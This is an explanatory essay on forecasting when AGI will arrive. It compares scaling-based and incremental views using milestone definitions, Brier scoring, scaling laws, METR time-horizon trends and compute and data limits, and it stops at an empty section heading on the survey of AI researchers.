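# When Will AGI Arrive? Weighing Incremental and Scaling-Based Forecasts by Track Records and Base Rates

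## What an AGI timeline forecast is and how it can be judged

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable intellectual work at least as well as people. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some named milestone on the way to it, will arrive. Experts' timelines differ by a decade or more. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought two experts together in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) in 2027. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had a median date of 2040 for full automation, meaning he thought it equally likely to come before or after that year.

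Patel found that Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on more than he had expected. Kokotajlo gave a chance above 50% that runaway improvement in AI would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave the same event around 20%. That gap is real, but smaller than their headline dates suggest. Erdil also expected AI to keep advancing, and predicted that AIs would be able to beat any video game on the Steam store within a year and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

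Kokotajlo's forecast lies near the scaling end of a range of views. On the scaling view, applying more computing power, data and AI-assisted research to broadly current methods will bring AGI soon. On the incremental view, at the other end, current systems are improving step by step, but AGI or its effects will take much longer. Some people hold the incremental view because they think today's systems lack an ability that general intelligence needs, others because they expect firms and institutions to adopt AI slowly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of what might follow human-level AI, describes both views. Extrapolating the past decade's growth leads to forecasts for the next decade that "sound like science-fiction", while on the incremental view AGI might matter about as much as the internet or smartphones did, and arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt. Many people mix the two views.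 For example, someone might expect very capable AI by 2030 but doubt that most offices will look different by 2035.

The argument depends on four ways of improving a model, which Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists as the drivers of recent progress. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large amount of writing, and in doing so picks up language, facts and some reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens behavior that earned a reward, such as writing code that passed its tests. Developers can also use more computation when the model is answering ("test-time compute"), so that it can work through a problem at length or try it several times. Agent scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps.

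### What is supposed to arrive

A forecast date means little unless we know which milestone it refers to. Four well-known forecasting efforts use six different targets. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers about two milestones, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers one round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts). Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has hosted Matthew Barnett's (2020) AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, since August 2020. The AI Futures Project follows milestones inside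 AI companies, including the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the first, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on the second.

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code |
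| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI |
| AGI (LEAP) | A commercially available system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor |
| HLMI | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
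| Full automation of labor | For every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers |
| AGI (Metaculus) | One system passes a long Turing test, assembles a model car and reaches set scores on a knowledge test and a programming test |

Apart from Metaculus, the list runs roughly from easiest to hardest. An automated coder has to master one job at one kind of company, and the bar is a little lower than it looks, since a company might rather lose its programmers than its AI even if the programmers were still useful. A superhuman AI researcher also needs what the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls research taste (skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results). Harder still are AI that at least equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI, for "top-human-expert-dominating") and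 then superintelligence, which is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional. Kokotajlo's 2027 date was for superintelligence, so it isn't early because he chose an easy target.

LEAP's definition of AGI covers law, accounting and every other desk job, but not manual work. The two survey milestones, HLMI and full automation of labor, also cover surgeons and truck drivers, and they require machines to do the work more cheaply than people. An AI that did all office work superbly at three times the human wage would meet LEAP's definition but neither survey milestone.

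To meet Metaculus's definition of AGI, a single unified system must pass four tests, which Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, lists in full. It must get through a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to unmask it as a machine, and be able to assemble the equivalent of a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from human-readable instructions. It must also average 90% on a broad question-and-answer test, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer. 80,000 Hours argues in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that this definition is both too strict and too lenient. The robotics requirement could remain unmet long after AI can do remote office jobs. But the tests don't cover long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to do most of those jobs.

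The list is odd because a forecasting site needs criteria that somebody can check, and such criteria are narrow. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) think that this narrowing probably makes the dates on such sites earlier than those in expert surveys. The broader definitions are vaguer about who decides whether AGI has arrived. LEAP counts it as having arrived when more than half of its panel agree that it has. Another definition depends on whom an AI company would rather fire, which an outsider would have trouble establishing.

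Forecasts for two nearly identical targets can be decades apart. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, but full automation of labor a 50% chance only by 2116. This is strange because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation. Both questions told respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap, but they point out that only the HLMI question assumed that science would continue without major disruption, and that only the other question had respondents first consider particular jobs one at a time. Some respondents may also have pictured actual adoption despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues make a similar mistake when they describe the 2116 estimate as one that requires economic deployment.

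The definition of HLMI also varies between surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that defined it as machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is a far lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Differences in HLMI dates between surveys may therefore reflect different wording rather than a change in researchers' views.

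Sarma and colleagues sort the targets by stage: the first time a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it; its deployment in widely used products; and the start of measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. Computer scientists tend to forecast the capability and economists the effects, so one can predict AGI by 2030 and the other no major impact on labor until 2045, and both can be right. Differences in definition explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues also observe that people who share a background, an employer and a body of evidence still often disagree widely about timelines. When Kokotajlo and Erdil estimated the probability of the same event by the same deadline, one's estimate was more than twice the other's.

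### One forecast, many dates

Any careful date is based on a probability distribution, which spreads the chances over a range of years. Forecasters rarely write one out year by year. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three points, either the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, or the chances that it would be feasible by three given years (usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead). They then fitted a smooth curve through each person's points and averaged the curves. The average curve for HLMI crosses 50% in 2047.

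That crossing point is the median. The mode is the single most likely year, which can differ from the median. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the other 45% spread thinly over later decades. The mode is 2028, even though the forecaster sees an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive that year. The cumulative probability is 45% by the end of 2029 and 55% by the end of 2030, so the median is 2030.

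This distinction caused trouble for Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), whose *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superhuman during 2027. That was their modal year when they published it in April 2025, but their medians were later. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AGI was then 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. When the group published new numbers, several newspapers compared the old mode with new figures of a different kind and reported a longer delay than the group had made. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years that he has since more than reversed.

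A median still leaves out most of the distribution. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave three dates each for the automated coder. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Lifland gave 10% by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. The period between the 10% and 90% dates is an 80% interval, meaning the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the true date falls inside it. Kokotajlo's interval is a little over three years long and Lifland's is more than forty. Their 10% dates are only five months apart, so they nearly agree about how soon the automated coder could arrive. They disagree much more about how late it could arrive. Lifland's forecast combines much of the scaling view with some of the incremental view, because it also leaves a 10% chance that coding won't be fully automated until after October 2070.

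Forecasts also have conditions, which people tend to leave out when they quote a date. The LEAP experts' median year for AGI is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, but all three figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. If one person had given all these answers, that person's overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the chance would reach 50% around 2057. The AI Futures Project's August dates assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible. In November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments imposed a long pause next spring, that condition would not hold and the forecast could not be tested.

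### Keeping score

The usual measure for a probability forecast is the Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a single yes-or-no question it is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A shrug of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Scorers average the results over many questions.

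Because the errors are squared, forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. Suppose someone believes that an event is 80% likely. If they say 80%, they can expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If they say 100% to sound decisive, they can expect 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, which is worse.

Calibration is a related test. Of all the events to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% should happen. Good forecasts need calibration, but it isn't enough. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. The Brier score also measures this ability. That forecaster averages 0.21, while one who can tell wet days from dry ones scores much closer to zero.

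Neither test works on an AGI date yet. Calibration needs many events, and AGI will arrive once if it arrives at all. Until it does, nobody can say how far off a median of 2030 or 2050 was. As years pass, we can test only the part of a forecast's distribution that covers them. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* attempts to set up such a test. It restates the AI company Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" precisely enough for events to prove it true or false, and gives it about a 6% chance. If the date passes without such a system, its forecast will score 0.0036, and a forecast of 50% will score 0.25. These scores are useful, but they don't test what a forecast says about later years. Two forecasters who both gave 5% to the years through 2027 will get the same score, even if one has a median of 2032 and the other has a median of 2080.

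So an AGI forecast has to be judged for now on nearer questions. The Redwood post expresses the wish that Anthropic had also made intermediate predictions, and *AI 2027* contains many. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) could therefore compare the forecast's first year with events while its AGI date was still open. It found that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. The Forecasting Research Institute instead used the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR. This is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel to predict the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes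 for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Feedback that fast is valuable, and no AGI date can provide it, but the weak point is the inference from the stand-in to the target. Lifland and colleagues had based their forecasts of the automated coder on METR's time horizons, and by August 2026 they said they were dissatisfied with this method. They did not know what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other measures, how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and how fast AI revenue grows, and found that all three gave similar dates. The agreement reassured them somewhat, but it does not settle whether any of the three can be used to predict when AI will be able to do all other jobs.

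## The scaling view: AGI soon, from trends in computing power and capability

The argument for AGI within a few years rests on two trends. AI companies keep increasing the computing power behind their models, at a rate that has been fairly easy to predict, and models get better as computing power and other inputs grow. The argument concludes that if both trends continue for a few more years, AI will do most intellectual work as well as people can, without anyone having to make a fundamental discovery first.

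The growth in inputs is the easiest part to document. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled data on 500 machines from 2019 to 2025 and found that performance doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5-fold a year. Researchers also keep finding training methods that get the same result from fewer calculations. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that gain at roughly 3.5-fold a year. If we multiply the two rates, the effective computing power of a training run of fixed length grows nearly ninefold each year.

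### What more computing power buys

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Developers can forecast it with a scaling law. As *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains, a researcher fits a formula to many small, cheap training runs and then uses it to predict the loss of a much larger one before paying for it. The best-known formula comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained over 400 models in 2022 and then built one, Chinchilla, to the resulting recipe:

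L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. If both the model and its training text were ten times larger, the loss would be 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, so halving the part of the loss above E would take a hundred times as much computation. This reduction is equivalent to narrowing the choice of next token from about 6.9 equally likely options to about 6.1.

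That looks like a poor return, and it is why companies need exponential growth in computing power to get steady improvement. E never shrinks. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes it as the irreducible loss inherent in language, since even a perfect reader can't always guess the next word.

Developers can also waste computing power by dividing it badly between model size and training text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication of the original study, restates its main rule that developers should double the training text whenever they double the size of a model. Earlier models were too big for their training text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to this rule, which required no extra chips, had the same effect as using 1.75 times as much computing power for a model the size of GPT-2, and four times as much for one the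 size of Google's PaLM.

But a scaling law predicts average error on text, and nobody can tell from a loss of 1.81 whether a model can debug a program. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses "emergent abilities", which appear only in larger models, and "inverse scaling", where larger models do worse at a task. Some abilities may seem to emerge suddenly because of how they are scored. If a model has to get all ten steps of a task right, it succeeds 11% of the time at 80% accuracy per step and 60% of the time at 95%, so a smooth improvement in each step can look like a new ability when only the finished task is scored. This arithmetic doesn't help anyone predict which abilities will appear at what size, so a forecaster needs some other way to get from computing power to a date for AGI.

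### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the human brain as that link. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, was about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She started from an estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and guessed that a transformative model would need about ten times as many to run.

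Training the model would take far more computation, and Cotra estimated how much in six ways, which she called anchors. The smallest estimate was the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ calculations a second for a billion seconds (some 30 years), that comes to 10²⁴ calculations. The largest, around 10⁴¹, was all the computation that animals' nervous systems had done over the course of evolution. Three anchors in between used scaling laws to estimate how much data a roughly brain-sized neural network would need. Training such a network takes more computation the longer it has to act before it gets feedback on its performance. The last anchor based the number of parameters on the size of the human genome.

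Cotra gave most of the weight to the anchors based on brain-sized networks, then combined all the anchors to estimate the probability that any given amount of computation would be enough. She then forecast how much computation the best-funded project could afford each year, given falling chip prices, better algorithms and growing budgets. The chance that a project could afford enough reached 50% around 2050.

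The largest anchor is seventeen orders of magnitude above the smallest, so the forecast date depends heavily on the weight each one gets. Cotra assumed that chip prices would halve and algorithms would become twice as efficient about every two and a half years. At those rates, once budgets stop growing, a requirement ten times larger delays AI by about four years. OpenAI's GPT-4 later took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. That is twenty times the raw childhood figure at the bottom of the range, but GPT-4 was not transformative. Cotra had given that anchor little weight.

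In August 2022 she moved her median estimate to 2040. She had lowered the bar to AI that could automate AI research, because she expected such AI to soon lead to the remaining capabilities. She also thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough, and she now accounted for the help programmers would get from earlier models. Others who forecast from computing power have moved their estimates in the same direction, and Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates from such forecasting models are now in the 2030s.

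### Measuring ability in hours of human work

A more direct comparison has mostly replaced the one with the brain. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Another is to rewrite a tool that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster, which takes eight hours.

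To time the tasks, METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary one. For 21 tasks without human times, the researchers estimated the length themselves. They then had AI agents try each task about eight times and fitted this curve to each agent's results:

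chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When a task is as long as the agent's horizon, log h − log t is zero, which σ turns into a 50% chance of success.

A hypothetical agent with a one-hour horizon and a typical β would succeed at 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks, about 35% of two-hour tasks and 12% of ten-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. These times measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete.

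The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Across the 12 leading models that Kwa and colleagues measured, it doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

The doubling time has since shortened. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of 228 tasks, still found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. That same month Cotra, who had by then joined METR, forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. She soon wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative". In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,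 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put METR's latest doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models now reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The faster rate may come from the way METR measures. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set, which is one reason the harder tasks in the November report matter.

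Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed that easier range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the apparent acceleration in those years may be an artifact. But this can't explain the rapid growth that followed. According to Kinniment and colleagues, the horizon was already past that range in March 2025, at about an hour. It then grew to 27 hours in 20 months, which is 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. This estimate is rough because it compares different sets of tasks, but it is much closer to 3.6 months than to seven.

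The estimates of how long the tasks take humans are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. It found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It did not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If so, the long tasks are harder than their times suggest, which could also change the doubling time.

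### From 27 hours to a working year

If the trend continues, the wait between two horizons is the number of doublings between them (the base-2 logarithm of their ratio) multiplied by the doubling time. Going from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings, and reaching a working year of about 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings from the same starting point.

| Horizon at 50% success | Doublings from 27 hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
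|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | about 9 months (August 2027) | about 18 months (May 2028) |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | about 22 months (September 2028) | about 43 months (June 2030) |

Kwa and colleagues made the same projection in 2025 and expected AI to reach a working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The date in the slow column is now just before the start of that range.

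The core of the scaling view's case for AGI soon is that AI able to do year-long projects at a reasonable price could presumably do most office work, including AI research. Few assignments that a company gives to one employee take more than a year of uninterrupted work. Some holders of the view expect such AI even sooner. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, partly because they expect AI to accelerate AI research.

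The table is based on a constant doubling time, though the doubling time has already changed once. It also relies on the assumption that an AI able to do a week's work needs only more of the same kind of improvement to do a year's work. It uses software tasks with checkable answers as a guide to other work, but METR itself expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The horizons are also for a 50% success rate, which is usually too low for an employee to keep a job.

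Holders of the scaling view have a good answer to some of this. A fixed discount on an exponential trend causes only a fixed delay. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the gap between 50% and 80% success at about two doublings, which adds 7 months at the fast rate and 14 at the slow one. If horizons on ordinary work are ten times shorter than on METR's tasks, AI needs another 3.3 doublings, which adds one year at the fast rate and two at the slow one. Even with both discounts, AI would reach a horizon of one working year in the first half of 2030 at the fast rate and around August 2033 at the slow one.

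This answer fails if the discount grows with time. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it does, because the gap between extrapolated METR horizons and OpenAI's record of its own internal work is widening. The answer also doesn't help with very high reliability. Many jobs need a success rate of at least 99%, and METR can't measure horizons at that rate with its present tasks.

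### Todd's argument from four drivers

Benjamin Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030*, which 80,000 Hours published in March 2025, tried to explain why the trends should continue, which trend lines alone can't do. The companion review of expert opinion by 80,000 Hours had found no group of experts reliable enough to rule in or rule out AGI arriving soon, so Todd looked at what was producing the progress and how long it could last.

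His four drivers (pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and agent scaffolding) strengthen one another. Better pretraining gives reinforcement learning more to build on, and a model that makes fewer reasoning mistakes can get further through a long task. If one driver weakens, another can compensate, so disappointing returns from pretraining needn't stop progress.

Todd expected all four to continue until at least 2028, and perhaps until 2032. Extrapolating from tests, he thought this would produce AI that was better than people at coding and scientific reasoning and could complete projects lasting several weeks on its own. But each further step needs several times more money and computing power than the one before, and more researchers. He expected companies to start running short of these resources around 2030. He concluded that by then, either AI would have reached something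 like AGI or progress would probably have slowed considerably. He acknowledged that AI might remain a tool if it could not learn to handle long, ill-defined work that depends on a lot of context.

According to this argument, the chance of AGI in any given year is unusually high until about 2030 and lower afterwards. A forecaster can accept the argument, give AGI about even odds by 2030, and still think AGI could take decades if it has not arrived by then. Lifland's August forecast for the automated coder followed much the same pattern.

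Reinforcement learning was the driver of progress with the most room to grow, because companies had been spending only a small part of their computing power on it and could increase that part much faster than the total. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, put the recent growth in time horizons at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post therefore predicted a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027, though it still treated a median of three years to AGI as reasonable. METR's figures showed no slowdown by November 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027.

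### Can the inputs keep growing?

Exponential growth in inputs has to end eventually, but the scaling view requires it to last only a few more years. Pilz and colleagues found that the cost and power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year. In March 2025 the largest, xAI's Colossus, had about $7 billion of hardware and needed 300 megawatts of power. At that rate of growth, a single machine would need about $220 billion of hardware and nearly 10 gigawatts by March 2030. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), all the world's AI chips needed a little over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, roughly twice what New York City consumes.

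AI companies may run short of money for data centers before they run short of electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. The companies would then have to draw on savings, borrow or find new investors. They can do so for years if AI revenue grows quickly enough to persuade lenders, so the trend in computing power depends partly on AI sales.

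Growth in computing power from new chips has already slowed. Epoch AI found that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The 2023 rate reflected the rush for Nvidia's H100 chips after ChatGPT, so it was unlikely to last. Hints of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The largest sites show less sign of slowing. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing power in one data center has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024.

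In a model by Whitfill and colleagues, halving growth in computing power also halves growth in the time horizon, because the horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and better algorithms depend on computing power for experiments. They checked part of this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same methods. Horizons rose with training compute roughly as their model requires, with some leveling off at the top. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, they projected a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and a seven-year delay at 80% success.

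The past three years fit this model badly. On a logarithmic scale, growth in new chip capacity fell by about half after 2023, yet time horizons grew faster. This is an imperfect test because Whitfill and colleagues modeled one company's research computing, which can outgrow the world's supply of chips, and because new chips take time to affect new models. But something besides computing power must have been raising time horizons. Two candidates are reinforcement learning, whose boost may be temporary, and AI's help with research, which the model excludes by assumption. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that AI labor has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without hitting a shortage of computing power, which counts against the strongest claims about bottlenecks. He still considers it plausible that a shortage will slow progress later, especially if the best new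 algorithms prove useful only in very large training runs.

The supply of text is the remaining limit. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would use it all between 2026 and 2032. At Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, that much text would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ calculations to train, or about 1,300 times GPT-4's total. If training computation grows fourfold a year, it would reach that level about five years after GPT-4's release in 2023. Developers can stretch the supply by training on the same text several times, but the standard scaling law applies only when each token is used once. Reinforcement learning avoids much of the problem, because the model produces its own attempts and learns from their scores. It works best where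 a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, but computers can't check the results of much office work.

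## The incremental view: better chatbots, with AGI further off

People who expect AGI later than the scaling view suggests usually have one of three reasons. Some think current systems lack a particular ability that more computing power won't supply. Others think nobody yet knows how many abilities are missing. A third group expects AI to keep improving quickly but thinks the economy will take decades to absorb it. These arguments often appear together but support different conclusions. Someone who accepts only the argument about slow adoption can also accept every date in the extrapolation of METR's time horizons.

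### Something is missing

For Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, the missing piece is a world model. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defined this as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would follow. In symbols:

s′ = f(s, a)

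Here s is the current state, a is the action, and s′ is the predicted result. A system that has f can plan by imagining several series of actions, applying f once per action to predict where each series leads, and picking the one whose predicted end is closest to its goal. LeCun said that almost no current AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, which makes them bad at choosing actions and possibly dangerous. His full list of requirements, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes from a Paris talk, also includes persistent memory, reasoning, and planning that can break a goal into smaller ones.

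LeCun argues that a model can't learn all this from text, and he supports the claim with a calculation reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes a token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerve has carried roughly 2 megabytes a second to the brain, or 115 terabytes in all. The child has therefore taken in about as much data by eye as the model gets from text, and the child's data shows how objects move and what causes what.

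The comparison is weaker than it looks because bytes measure volume, and most of what reaches the eye in one second repeats what reached it the second before. Children born blind get none of those 115 terabytes and still learn to reason and plan, but they have touch and hearing, so LeCun's broader point about the senses may still hold. His conclusion is also about training on text alone, while leading models now learn from images too and, through reinforcement learning, from the results of their own attempts.

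LeCun's best evidence comes from physical tasks. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said in Seoul in October that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He also granted that language models do well at programming and mathematics, where the next step is easier to predict. That is a large concession under LEAP's definition of AGI, which leaves out manual work. Better world models may be necessary for HLMI, which includes manual work, and much less important for desk jobs. A software agent can often manage without foresight, because it can run the program, see what broke and undo the change. Foresight matters more for office tasks such as signing a contract, where mistakes are expensive and hard to reverse.

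LeCun has not changed his view. He said in April that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. He has a commercial interest in this view because he is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build world models. The heads of the big AI companies likewise have a commercial interest in short timelines.

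François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library, is more concerned with how AI systems learn. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, given what a system already knows and how much practice it gets. A model trained on millions of programs might write excellent code and still do poorly by this definition, because it needed so much practice. Chollet designed puzzles to test this efficiency. Each has a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people can do this without preparation, but language models did badly for years. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved about three quarters of a set of them. Supporters of scaling concluded that models gained the missing ability as soon as they could think for longer.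 But o3 used a great deal of computation on each puzzle, so its score doesn't show that it learns as efficiently as a person. Chollet has since released harder versions.

Dwarkesh Patel made the most practical version of the argument in 2025. New employees are often not much use in their first week, but they become useful over months as they learn how the firm works, remember corrections and notice their own mistakes. A language model's parameters don't change while it works, so it loses whatever it learned in one session unless someone saves notes for the next. Patel thought this would keep models out of most jobs however clever they became. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as people do across white-collar work.

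*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, November 2026) defends a forecast of superintelligence by 2030. Patel still thinks it "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it could automate all white-collar work, and he remarks that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. But he now expects AI to acquire the missing ability in a different way. AI research resembles mathematics in that a computer can check many of its results, such as the loss on unseen text or the time a model needs to master an unfamiliar video game. Patel expects AI that is good at this research to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and so to produce systems that are general in the way people are.

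Whether AI can speed up research that much is a separate dispute. But Patel's change of mind exposes a gap in every argument that AGI is far off because today's models lack some ability. The forecaster also needs a reason to think that researchers, with AI's help, will take a long time to develop that ability.

### The survey of AI researchers

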